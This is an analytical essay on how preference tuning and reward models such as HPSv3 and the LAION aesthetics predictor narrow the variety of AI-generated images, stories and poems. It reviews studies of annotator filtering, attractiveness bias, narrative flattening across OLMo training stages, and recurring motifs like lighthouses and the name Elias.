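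They also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, odd exposure or similar effects from AVA, an archive of entries to an online photography contest. For each photograph, a generator made a clean picture of the same content from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both against a caption that asked for the effect. The clean picture scored 5.9 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher where the photograph imitated or showed worn film. Most HPSv3 scores fall between 0 and 15, so this is a large gap.

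These tests show that HPSv3's score can outweigh what the user asked for, but not that the score represents a compromise between tastes, because no one in the tests said which picture they liked. If few prompts in its training data asked for blur, HPSv3 may also never have learned to score blurry pictures higher when the prompt requests them.

Guo and colleagues consider the objection that pleasing the majority is a sensible default. They accept this, but not that general preferences justify overriding an explicit request. Their argument holds regardless of how public tastes divide, because the person who asked for a bleak picture is the one who has to use it.

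### Removing disagreement before training

HPSv3's developers removed most split votes before training. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the developers' own report, they trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' shared verdict exceeded 95%. They also accepted only annotators whose judgments matched those of professional artists at least 80% of the time. About 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40 years old.

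Dropping pairs on which viewers disagree could be worse for an unusual picture than averaging their ratings. Suppose half of viewers love a blurred, dark photograph, the other half dislike it, and a pair stays in the data only if at least 95% of viewers choose the same picture. Viewers split evenly between the dark photograph and a polished one, so that pair is dropped. Against a failed picture, such as a garbled blur, the dark photograph's admirers choose it and the other half choose at random. It wins 75% of the votes, so that pair is dropped too. Everyone prefers the polished picture to the failed one, so only that pair remains, and the data include no comparison with the dark photograph.

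With the filter, the reward model has no evidence about the dark photograph, so it has to score the photograph by its resemblance to pictures in its training data, where the blurred picture lost. Without the filter, the dark photograph would have come second of the three. This is one way HPSv3 could have learned to score all blur low, though nobody has tested whether it did.

The artist test excludes annotators entirely if they fail it. An annotator who agrees with the artists about everything except dark or abstract work, and finds such work in a quarter of the pairs, would match them 75% of the time and fail, so their judgments of ordinary pictures would be lost too. The test favors a single standard, though not necessarily one that prefers inoffensive pictures, since artists may like difficult work more than the public does.

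A model trained on the filtered data still predicts ordinary preferences fairly well. *HPSv3* (2025) reports that its model picks the winner in 76.9% of pairs on its own test set, 17 points more than PickScore. A developer comparing accuracy figures would have good reason to choose it, but those figures don't show how it scores pictures when the prompt asks for an angry face.

Other developers now filter out disagreement among AI judges. In *Beyond Absolute Scores*, Jia, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an aesthetic scorer on pictures and edited versions of them, keeping an edit only if all three AI judges agreed it was an improvement. Five human evaluators, including designers and lay people, broadly agreed with the sizes assigned to the improvements (a rank correlation of 0.74 on 500 pairs). But an edit that improved a picture for some viewers and spoiled it for others was unlikely to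 reach the training data.

### Whose votes are in the LAION predictor

The LAION aesthetics predictor averages votes instead of filtering them, and rates any image from 1 to 10. It affects image models before preference tuning begins. LAION, a German-founded non-profit, used it to select about 1.2 billion images from a larger collection, and Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on them.

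Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced where its ratings came from.

| Source | Images | Average ratings per image | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 LAION volunteers |

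Some of the predictor's training scores average the ratings of many photographers, but the score of a typical image in the two smaller sources is one enthusiast's opinion. Fifty volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings in the second. LAION's founder built the predictor alone and gave the three sources equal weight because the results looked best to him.

Its scores are lopsided, which matches this history. Taylor and colleagues used it to score 81,444 artworks from the WikiArt site, with 6.5 as the threshold for high quality, as is common in research. Of 214 street scenes by the French painter Edouard Cortès, 208 passed. Only one of 762 works by Picasso passed, and none of 479 by Dalí did. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6.

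AVA kept the full distribution of votes for each photograph. It found that photographs with a wide spread of votes tended to be unconventional, for example in their photographic technique, and that contests on themes such as fear drew lower scores overall. The predictor learned only the average for each image. A wide spread alone does not lower an average, so unconventional photographs can score low only if more people dislike them than like them, or if those who dislike them feel more strongly.

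### One team's taste instead of everyone's

Some image developers have concluded that pooling tastes causes bland pictures. Krea (2025), which makes image-generation tools, released a model called FLUX.1 Krea on July 31, 2025, with an account of how its team had tried to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and bright, smooth surfaces. A blog post, *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), quotes the team's central argument. The team says large and varied preference data help with goals that have a right answer, such as correct anatomy or legible text, but calls mixing different people's preferences about taste "almost adversarial". If one user loves high fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, the team argues, merging their choices gives a result that is "not biased enough to make either party happy".

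According to a summary of *FLUX 1 Krea*, the team started from a base model that had not yet gone through the usual preference tuning. It fine-tuned the model on hand-picked images and some synthetic ones, then ran several rounds of preference optimization on its own comparisons. The annotators knew the model's weaknesses and chose according to a definite artistic direction. Fewer than a million examples were enough. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* reports that the model had drifted toward symmetry, soft textures and bland composition when the team tried public preference datasets.

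Krea's account is the clearest statement of the averaging claim by people who build such models, and its remedy apparently worked. But the fashion example doesn't quite support the claim. A picture halfway between a fashion photograph and a line drawing would probably please neither user, and when tastes are that far apart, the highest average rating goes to one group's favorite. Training on comparisons better explains the result Krea describes, because a symmetrical, softly lit picture that reliably beats ordinary drafts can win more often than either favorite.

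Krea also changed the base model, the fine-tuning images, the annotators and the amount of data all at once, and any of these changes could have removed the AI look. Guo and colleagues found that Flux Krea followed requests for ugly pictures better than the other Flux models. They suggest that this is because it came from a model with no earlier tuning, or because tuning toward one taste preserved some flexibility. To separate these explanations, someone would have to tune the same base model twice with equal amounts of data, once on one person's choices and once on many people's.

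A model tuned to one taste also serves people with other tastes poorly. Krea describes its next model, Krea 2, as a tool for exploring many styles and moods rather than getting "a single polished default".

### Attractive faces

People can also share a bias, and pooling their judgments then contributes little to the result. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them all the faces were AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Some participants ranked by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

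The researchers compared the two real photographs in each set, so differences between real and generated images could not affect the result. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked only about image quality (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

To see how this could affect a public ranking of generators, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' rankings to simulate contests between AI and real faces. When the AI faces were more attractive (67.9 against 34.1), they finished 124 Elo points ahead, enough to win about two thirds of contests. When the real faces were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), they led by only 12 points. The two leads are not directly comparable, because the gap in attractiveness was much smaller in the second case.

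Researchers altered 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time, and measured how closely each reward model's score tracked the change. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore (0.64), MPS (0.49), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30). ImageReward's annotators were told to judge fidelity and match to the prompt, not personal taste, which may explain the difference.

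The LAION predictor showed no clear preference for attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues treat it as a control that did not learn from human preferences, but it learned from human ratings of more than 400,000 images. Training on people's judgments therefore does not always produce a bias toward attractiveness.

Researchers used the reward model HPSv2.1 to steer image generators given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate model rated the attractiveness of the resulting faces from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, steering raised the average rating from 0.15 to 0.87. HPSv2.1's score also rose, even though the faces matched the prompt less.

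Each participant's ranking followed their own idea of attractiveness, so a reward model trained on one participant's rankings would probably learn the bias too, as with typicality bias. Pooling could still affect which faces score highest. If people partly disagree about who is attractive, a pooled score would mostly reflect the tastes they share, and generated faces would move toward a conventional idea of beauty. Mannering and colleagues have the ratings to check this, since about nine people judged each face, but their analysis does not compare participants' tastes.

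### Nearly everyone's dislike or a few people's love

A picture can get a low score from a reward model whether viewers agree in disliking it or are divided over it. Suppose viewers rate a grim picture on a ten-point scale and the average is 3.4. Every viewer may have given it a 3 or a 4, in which case almost nobody loses anything if a generator stops making such pictures by default. But the average would also be 3.4 if a fifth of viewers gave it a 9 and the rest gave it a 2. That fifth would then lose a kind of picture they love, and the picture would be divisive in the sense that the claim about averaging requires.

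As with stories, telling them apart requires the same identified viewers to rate both the grim picture and the conventional one, and to repeat some of their ratings later. For Guo and colleagues' prompts asking for ugly pictures, viewers should say separately whether the picture is what the prompt asked for and whether they like it. The human check in that study covered only whether the picture matched the prompt.

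AVA's vote distributions can distinguish a photograph that nearly everyone marked down from one that split the voters. The AVA paper's finding about unconventional photographs is the best evidence here that unusual pictures divide people instead of simply repelling them. But voters judged each photograph against a contest theme, so some of the spread may reflect disagreement about whether an entry fitted the theme. The per-photograph distributions also don't show whether the same voters admired all the odd pictures, which would make those voters a taste group.

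Guo and colleagues took their 2,928 photographs from AVA and their paintings from LAPIS, and both datasets record the average and spread of people's ratings. Their tests compared HPSv3's scores with captions, not with these ratings. If the photographs that HPSv3 scores lowest have low average ratings and narrow spreads, its scores reflect a dislike that most people share. If many of them have wide spreads, or averages as high as those of conventional photographs, HPSv3 is penalizing pictures that a substantial group of voters admired.

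## How much flatter does fiction become after preference tuning?

To measure how much preference tuning changes a model's fiction, researchers compare stories the model writes before and after tuning. A reward model's scores show only which works training favors, not how much the generator's writing changes. In 2024, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone does, and newer studies have looked for the same effect in stories.

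*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes variety across a model's answers from variety within a single answer. Fiction can lose either kind. A model's stories may come to resemble one another (sameness), or each story may keep one pace and mood from start to finish. Neither loss is the same as blandness. Only readers can judge blandness, but studies comparing training stages have relied mostly on software.

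### One model at four stages

The most detailed comparison is *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It used a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes versions from successive stages of training. The paper compared four of them: the base model, trained only to predict text; the version after supervised fine-tuning; the version after DPO; and the final version, also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check.

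Each version continued stories by human authors: 3,023 published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 written to prompts in workshops by recruited writers (the Tell Me a Story dataset), and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its sentences, had each version write the rest five times, and compared the results with the author's ending. The table shows the figures for the *New Yorker* stories.

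| Measure | Author | Base | Supervised | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict, % of sentences | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity, % | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Sadness and loss, % | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Neutral narration, % | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Variety of style across stories (authors = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

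The first row measures how evenly a story moves from one subject to the next. Software converts each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for sentences of similar meaning, and measures the distance between each sentence's list and the next. The score is the standard deviation of these distances divided by their mean, so it would be zero if all the distances were equal.

The human authors' steps from one sentence to the next averaged 1.133, with a standard deviation of 0.117. The final model's steps averaged slightly more, 1.167, but varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.095. So the model changes the subject about as much as a human author does, but it alternates less between staying on a subject and jumping to a new one. In one pair of endings to an amateur story, the author's went from a night of drinking in a pub to election day without a transition, while the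 model's stayed in the pub and had the characters plan a street dance.

The drop from 0.105 to 0.081 understates the change, because any collection of sentences has uneven distances, even in random order. To measure this baseline, Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each ending 200 times. The story authors' endings scored 0.023 higher in their real order than when shuffled, while the final model's endings scored only 0.005 higher. The part of the unevenness that depends on sentence order therefore shrinks by nearly 80%.

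### Less anger, but not less sadness

The next four rows come from a classifier that gives each sentence one of 28 emotion labels. Li and colleagues count anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict. The share of conflict sentences in the final model's endings is less than half the share in the authors' endings, and the share of neutral sentences is more than 1.5 times as large.

The measurements of anger and disgust are the closest to measuring blandness, since those emotions can put readers off. Sadness does not follow the same pattern. The final model writes slightly more sad sentences than the authors do, and slightly more fearful or nervous ones (10.3% against 8.0%), so preference tuning did not remove every feeling that a cautious writer might avoid. It is also unclear whether readers mind conflict, since the Reddit votes that Fein and colleagues studied favored stories with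 dark or ironic dialogue.

The labels also describe single sentences, so they can miss what happens in a story. A classifier would probably label nearly all of the kitchen inventory at the end of the bleak story as neutral, although that part is the most likely to divide readers. A polite family quarrel would not count as conflict. A rise in neutral narration could therefore mean blander stories or more restrained ones.

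The classifier makes many mistakes. It learned from GPT-5.5's labels for literary sentences, and on new sentences it matched GPT-5.5's choice among four broad groups 66% of the time. Li and colleagues argue that such errors blur the difference between human and machine text, so the true gaps are probably larger than the measured ones. In their simulation, a true gap of about 20 percentage points appeared as 10. This assumes the classifier makes the same errors on both kinds of text. If it is worse at recognizing anger in one kind, the errors could widen or narrow the measured gap.

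### How much the style narrows

For the last row of the table, software represents each ending's style as a point and measures how widely the points scatter. The base model's endings scatter six times as widely as the *New Yorker* authors' endings, and the final model's scatter about half as widely as the authors'.

The sixfold figure is weak evidence of training's effect because the base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned versions were also instructed to continue it in the same tone, style and voice. When Li and colleagues gave the base model that instruction in a separate comparison, its style variety on the *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.02 to 0.70. The supervised version scored 0.52 in the same comparison, the DPO version 0.34 and the final version 0.37. So most of the narrowing between the base model and the supervised version came from the instruction.

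The base model's writing was also odd. Its *New Yorker* endings averaged 498 words in 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 for the authors. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words, and all the versions wrote at 1.2, which is high enough to make a base model ramble.

The supervised and DPO versions, by contrast, received the same instruction and wrote endings of similar length, so comparing them gives the best estimate of what preference tuning did. After DPO, topic shifts became 9% less uneven, the share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell from 36.6% to 22.0%, and style variety fell by about 40%. The final round of reinforcement learning changed little.

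Another weakness of the comparison with human authors is that it sets one model against hundreds of writers, and a single novelist would also have a narrower style than a magazine. Li and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the five endings that each version of the model wrote for the same opening. Relative to the base model, the variation among the five was 0.83 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.37 after DPO. A reader who asked for another ending would therefore get one closer to the first after preference tuning.

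The style and topic measures both depend on models trained mostly on web prose, and Li and colleagues accept that this may exaggerate the distance between machine writing and literary fiction. They repeated the comparison with features that need no such model, including word length and the frequency of commas and dialogue markers. On these features, the final model's variety was 0.73 of the human authors', compared with 0.52 on the main measure, so the narrowing was about half as large.

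### Three other model families

Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three other models. The table shows the results for *New Yorker* stories. Emotional charge is the share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity. The human figure varies because each model family continued a different subset of the stories.

| Model | Emotional charge: authors | Base | Tuned | Style variety: base | Tuned |
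|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 32B | 41.0% | 79.2% | 20.7% | 6.03 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% | 0.47 | 0.09 |

In every model family, the tuned version writes less emotionally charged prose than its base model and shifts topics more evenly, although the change in topic shifts is tiny for Gemma (0.096 to 0.095). But only OLMo ends far below the human level of emotional charge. The other three start well above that level and end within about two points of it. On the two amateur collections, the tuned versions of those three stay above the human level, and Llama's emotional charge is more than twice that level.

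Style variety does not fall consistently either. It collapses in Gemma but hardly changes in Llama, where it rises on the amateur collections. All three base models were already less varied than the *New Yorker* authors. The amount of flattening in OLMo therefore doesn't generalize to all language models. These comparisons also include no intermediate versions of the models, so they can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the rest of post-training.

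### Why literary fiction changes most

The final OLMo model's endings had a similar emotional charge whichever collection the opening came from. The charge was 41.0% in the authors' endings and 20.7% in the model's for *The New Yorker*, 26.5% and 19.5% for Tell Me a Story, and 23.2% and 17.3% for StoryStar. *New Yorker* fiction loses the most because its authors' endings were farthest from the model's usual level. The model looks more faithful to the amateur stories only because their authors already wrote at a similar level.

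The same thing happened to style. Li and colleagues measured the distance between two bodies of writing with a statistic that is near zero when their styles are indistinguishable. The largest distance between any two human collections was 0.61, but between any two sets of the final model's endings it was 0.01. The final model's endings were 0.52 from the *New Yorker* authors and only 0.02 from each group of amateur authors. The prompt had asked for the same tone, style and voice as the opening, so the model failed to follow it, much as HPSv3 gives a pretty picture a higher score when the prompt asked for an ugly one.

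Topic shifts are an exception, because their unevenness fell slightly more on StoryStar (0.025) than on *The New Yorker* (0.023). Literary fiction therefore changes most in emotion and style, but not in pace.

If the two kinds of author stand for two tastes, the model moved to the amateur side instead of settling midway between them. This looks more like the larger group's favorite getting the highest average than like a compromise. The comparison is loose, though, because the collections show what people wrote, not what different readers like, and many people who enjoy literary fiction also enjoy amateur fiction.

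### Flattening or good editing?

Li and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting the idea that post-training acted on OLMo's fiction as a good editor would. An editor might make many of the same changes, because the base model's endings were overwrought, with conflict in nearly half of their sentences. A good editor would cut that back, smooth out the jumps and make the style consistent.

Their first reason is that training overshoots, leaving the final model more muted than human writing and farther from it than the base model was. Their figures support this only for neutral narration, and only narrowly, with the base model 15.5 points below human writers and the final model 16.4 points above them. For conflict, the base model was 26.7 points too high and the final model is 12.3 points too low, less than half as far away. Surprise and curiosity also end up closer to the human level. The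 final OLMo model is more muted than human writers, but on most of the emotion measures it is nearer to them than the base model was. The other three families fit the editing account even better, since their emotional charge on *New Yorker* stories ends up almost exactly at the human level.

The second reason is stronger. Professional editors helped produce the stories in *The New Yorker*, and the tuned model's style moves away from those stories, from a distance of 0.41 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.53 after DPO. One magazine's taste is a narrow standard of good editing, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, editing doesn't explain why the five endings to one opening become so alike, because an editor who improved five different drafts would not normally make them converge.

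### Elias and the lighthouse

Sameness is easier to see when a model has no opening to follow. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo) five short requests such as "Write a story." Each model answered each request 1,000 times, for 20,000 stories in total.

At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The 11 are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), one place (lighthouse) and seven occupations, such as keeper and clockmaker. More than half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character named Elias. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret." The name Elias is about 900 times rarer in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021.

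The comparison with novels exaggerates the difference somewhat, because novelists choose their own subjects and write at length. Nobody has asked 20,000 people to write a short story with no further guidance, and they might also fall back on a few stock ideas. But they would be unlikely to choose the same ones this often, and the four models came from four different developers.

OLMo's training data are public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The words are rare in the web text the model first learned from. They are more common in the stories used for post-training, and their share rises with each stage.

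| Post-training data for OLMo | Stories | With at least one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

These percentages describe the model's training data, not the stories it wrote after each stage. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the preferred text in each DPO pair. If the rejected texts mention lighthouses just as often, training on the pairs wouldn't push the model to write about them more. Preference data is therefore a plausible source of the habit, but the table doesn't show that judges favored it. Hamilton and Mimno leave open why so few examples had such a large effect.

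The training objective can amplify a small preference this much. Suppose a model writes stories of this kind 3% of the time before preference tuning, and the reward model scores them 0.55 points above other stories. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means readers prefer them 63% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution of the objective raises their share of the output to 88%. This would happen even if all readers shared a mild liking for lighthouses.

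The word counts do not show whether these stories are bland. The occupations suggest a cozy, old-fashioned world, and a lone lighthouse keeper is unlikely to upset anyone, but a horror story could also be set in a lighthouse.

### Are the plots alike too?

Two stories can both feature a lighthouse and have little else in common. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) compared whole narratives. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts, along with two human stories of 200 to 300 words for each, and had ten models write two stories for each prompt. A judge then read a reference story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative.

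Two people judged each of 100 of these sets, and they agreed 86% of the time. When the reference story came from a model, judges found a different model's story closer to it than a person's story 91% of the time. When the second story came from the same model as the reference, they picked it every time, but there were only seven such sets. Even when the reference was a human story, judges found the model's story closer than the other human story 73% of the time, though with only 11 sets, this could be chance.

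To cover all ten models, D K and Hatzel used software to summarize each story's themes, events and outcome and compare the summaries. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time. When the reference was a model's story, the method rated a human story closer to it than a model's only 9% to 17% of the time. When the reference was a human story, it rated the other human story closer 31% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that human and model stories were equally close.

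The second result, that a person's story resembles a machine's more than it resembles another person's, is what to expect if the machine writes near the middle of what people write. If each human story is a point and $V$ is the average squared distance from the points to their center, then two human stories picked at random are on average $2V$ apart in squared distance, while a story at the center is on average only $V$ from each. D K and Hatzel describe the leading models as converging on a "mean" narrative. When they used GPT-5 as the judge and kept only its most confident verdicts, it chose the other human story 7% of the time in comparisons with the leading models and 50% of the time in comparisons with the three small OLMo versions.

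Of all the measurements, this one comes closest to showing middle-ground work, but it uses the middle of the stories people wrote, which may not be the middle of what readers enjoy. The human stories also all had at least 100 upvotes, so they leave out whatever the forum's voters disliked. And the models may stay closer to the prompt while human writers wander from it in different directions, which would put the models' stories near the center for a reason unrelated to taste.

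Only the OLMo versions show the effect of a training stage. Of all the models in the study, the version with supervised fine-tuning alone was the least likely to produce two similar stories from one prompt. The versions trained further with DPO and reinforcement learning produced similar stories more often. D K and Hatzel left out the base model because it could not write coherent stories of the right length. They also claim that models converge more as they get larger and go through more post-training, but this claim relies on comparing small open models with large commercial ones, which differ in several ways.

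### Asking for something different

If a model can still write many kinds of story, a user might be able to get them by asking. D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing stories for the same prompt. They showed each model all the earlier machine stories and told it to write something as different as possible. Each model's stories became less alike, but they still resembled other machine stories far more than human ones.

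Changing the temperature did little either. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 made a clear difference only to the OLMo version that had not yet gone through preference tuning. The judge matched that version's stories with each other 99% of the time at 0.2 and 77% at 1.0. The change had little effect on the versions after DPO and reinforcement learning. A second common setting, which excludes the least likely words, had no consistent effect on any version. These results fit the idea that tuning makes one next word so probable that reweighting the alternatives hardly matters. The tests used the weakest of the study's three automatic judges, which agreed with people 77% of the time and was trained on stories by the same models, mostly from the same prompts.

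Prompting can work better on one narrow feature, the repetition of character names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. Without any countermeasure, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time. However, a list of banned names in the prompt mostly moved the repetition to other names, and it more than halved the share of names that real people have.

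A different procedure nearly eliminated the repetition of names by drawing on the many names that the models knew but seldom used. The model first writes the story with placeholders instead of names. It then proposes several sets of names with a probability for each, and a program picks among them. This alone reduced repetition by 89%. When the program also penalized names that the model had used often before, the reduction reached 95%, and the chance that two characters shared a name fell to 0.4%.

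The method works because a name can change without affecting the rest of the story. A plot can't be filled in afterwards. A thousand stories about a forgiving father would pass the test used by Mozo Quesada and colleagues if the daughter had a different name in each, and the researchers say that broader variety remains an open problem.

### Poems

There is less evidence about poetry. In the largest study, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), 16 open models wrote about 1.1 million poems across 15 forms and 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Some habits were specific to one family of models. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on the model's size, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models opened 17% of their poems with "in twilight's hush."

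As with names, the models have a wider range than they usually use. Each one rhymed at least 3,794 different words, yet the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of its rhymes. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the figure was 12%. Part of that gap comes from sample size, because a larger body of poems contains more distinct pairs and so has more pairs in its top 1%.

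All 16 models had already gone through post-training, so the study can't show whether preference tuning narrowed their vocabulary. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), an experiment on how readers respond to Czech poetry, cites a 2024 study in which machine poems were less varied than human ones in rhyme, meaning and other respects.

### What readers notice

None of these researchers asked readers whether the stories felt flat. For this reason, Li and colleagues make no claim about story quality, and they call a reader study the most important extension of their work. D K and Hatzel's judges decided only which stories were alike, and Hamilton and Mimno counted words.

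The two kinds of lost variety would also affect readers differently. Someone who asks for one story sees one lighthouse, and may like it. The repetition becomes obvious only to people who read many machine-written stories, such as teachers, editors or contest judges. An even pace or a lack of anger is present in every story, but a reader may take it for calm, competent prose. The software measures cannot show how many readers would miss the leaps and the anger, or whether they are the same people each time.

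## Is averaging over readers the cause, or something else in training?

OLMo's stories became flatter during post-training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing training stages shows where the change happens, but not which data or reward signals cause it. Pooling readers with different tastes is one possible cause, but several others would flatten fiction even if all readers had the same taste.

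One way to tell them apart is to imagine training only on comparisons from one taste group, such as readers who love bleak fiction. The explanations predict different results, though more than one may be true.

| Explanation | When the flattening appears | Effect of training on one taste group |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over readers | Preference tuning | The model writes work that this group loves and others dislike |
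| Supervised fine-tuning | Before anyone compares stories | Little change |
| Convergence in the base model | Before any post-training | Little change |
| Typicality bias | Preference tuning | The model still favors familiar work |
| Hard optimization of one score | Preference tuning | The stories are just as alike, but they are this group's favorites |
| Filtering for safety or copyright | Wherever developers apply the filter | Little change |

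### Narrowing before anyone compares stories

Supervised fine-tuning uses no comparisons, so any narrowing that appears by the end of this stage cannot come directly from pooling readers' choices.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured how similar a model's answers were after each stage of training. They asked 100 open-ended questions of two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, in two sizes each. They collected 50 answers per question and used software to score their similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most questions. DPO and the final round of reinforcement learning raised it only a little. However, the questions came from a set on which models tend to converge, so the later stages had less room to increase similarity.

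Stories also become more predictable during supervised fine-tuning. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had seven versions of two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then used a base model from the other family to measure the surprise of each word fragment, meaning how unlikely that model rated it given the text so far. After supervised fine-tuning, average surprise was 9% lower than for the base model's stories in OLMo-2 and 25% lower in Zephyr. After preference tuning with DPO, it was 7% and 24% lower than for the base models, so this step did not make the stories more predictable to an outside model.

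This doesn't entirely rule out a role for pooled preferences. Developers often generate training data with existing models, and Fortier and colleagues point out that the new model can inherit the old one's lack of variety. Preference tuning could therefore narrow one model's output, and a second model could learn that narrowness by imitation.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate target text, has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Depending on the model and the dataset, the outputs can be less or more varied than the target.

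OLMo's fiction also lost most of its stylistic variety before DPO, the first training stage to use preference comparisons, though largely because the prompt changed. Conflict had already fallen to about half the human authors' level by then, so most of this hint of blandness appeared before DPO. Surprise and curiosity fell below the human level only with DPO.

### Base models that already converge

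Fortier and colleagues argue that the narrowness comes from the base model and that supervised fine-tuning mostly reveals it. They tested this with metaphors because each has one central image that is easy to count. They fine-tuned a base Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They asked it for 100 metaphors on each topic. For every topic except hope, one image was clearly the most common.

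They next added a single metaphor on each topic to the training examples. If the model already favored that metaphor, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. If it was the model's sixth most common, it appeared in 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up metaphors from outside its range, such as time as a sandwich. They concluded that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

Their follow-up weakens that conclusion. Repeating the sandwich metaphor five to seven times, in well under 1% of the training examples, was enough to make the model use it. Real post-training data can easily repeat something that often. For instance, Hamilton and Mimno's 11 typical words appeared in 3% of the stories used for OLMo's supervised fine-tuning, although those stories were not copies of one another.

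Base models, which have had no preference training, provide stronger evidence. When Fortier and colleagues gave a base model a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time", it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening, the base Llama model called time a river in 87% of its answers, and the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Writing in the voice of an assistant was enough to make these models converge.

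Models can therefore produce similar work without preference tuning or disagreement among readers. But there are a few famous metaphors for time, while a short story can go almost anywhere, so stories may converge for other reasons. Fortier and colleagues also found that the most common image sometimes changed between the base model and its trained versions. Post-training can therefore affect which image a model produces most often, and readers' preferences could still influence that.

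### A taste for the familiar in every reader

Even a single reader's choices might produce bland fiction if that reader likes what is familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after seeing them often, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. They model it by adding a term to the reward:

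$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}(y)$ is how good the text really is for its purpose, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, which stands in for familiarity. The number $\alpha$ says how much raters reward familiarity. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the training objective gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

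When $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent is above 1, and training exaggerates the starting model's existing tendencies. Suppose the starting model writes the compromise 60% of the time and the bleak story 40%, and the two are equally good. The trained generator writes the compromise 69% of the time with an exponent of 2, and 88% of the time with an exponent of 5. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would reproduce the raters' bias more faithfully.

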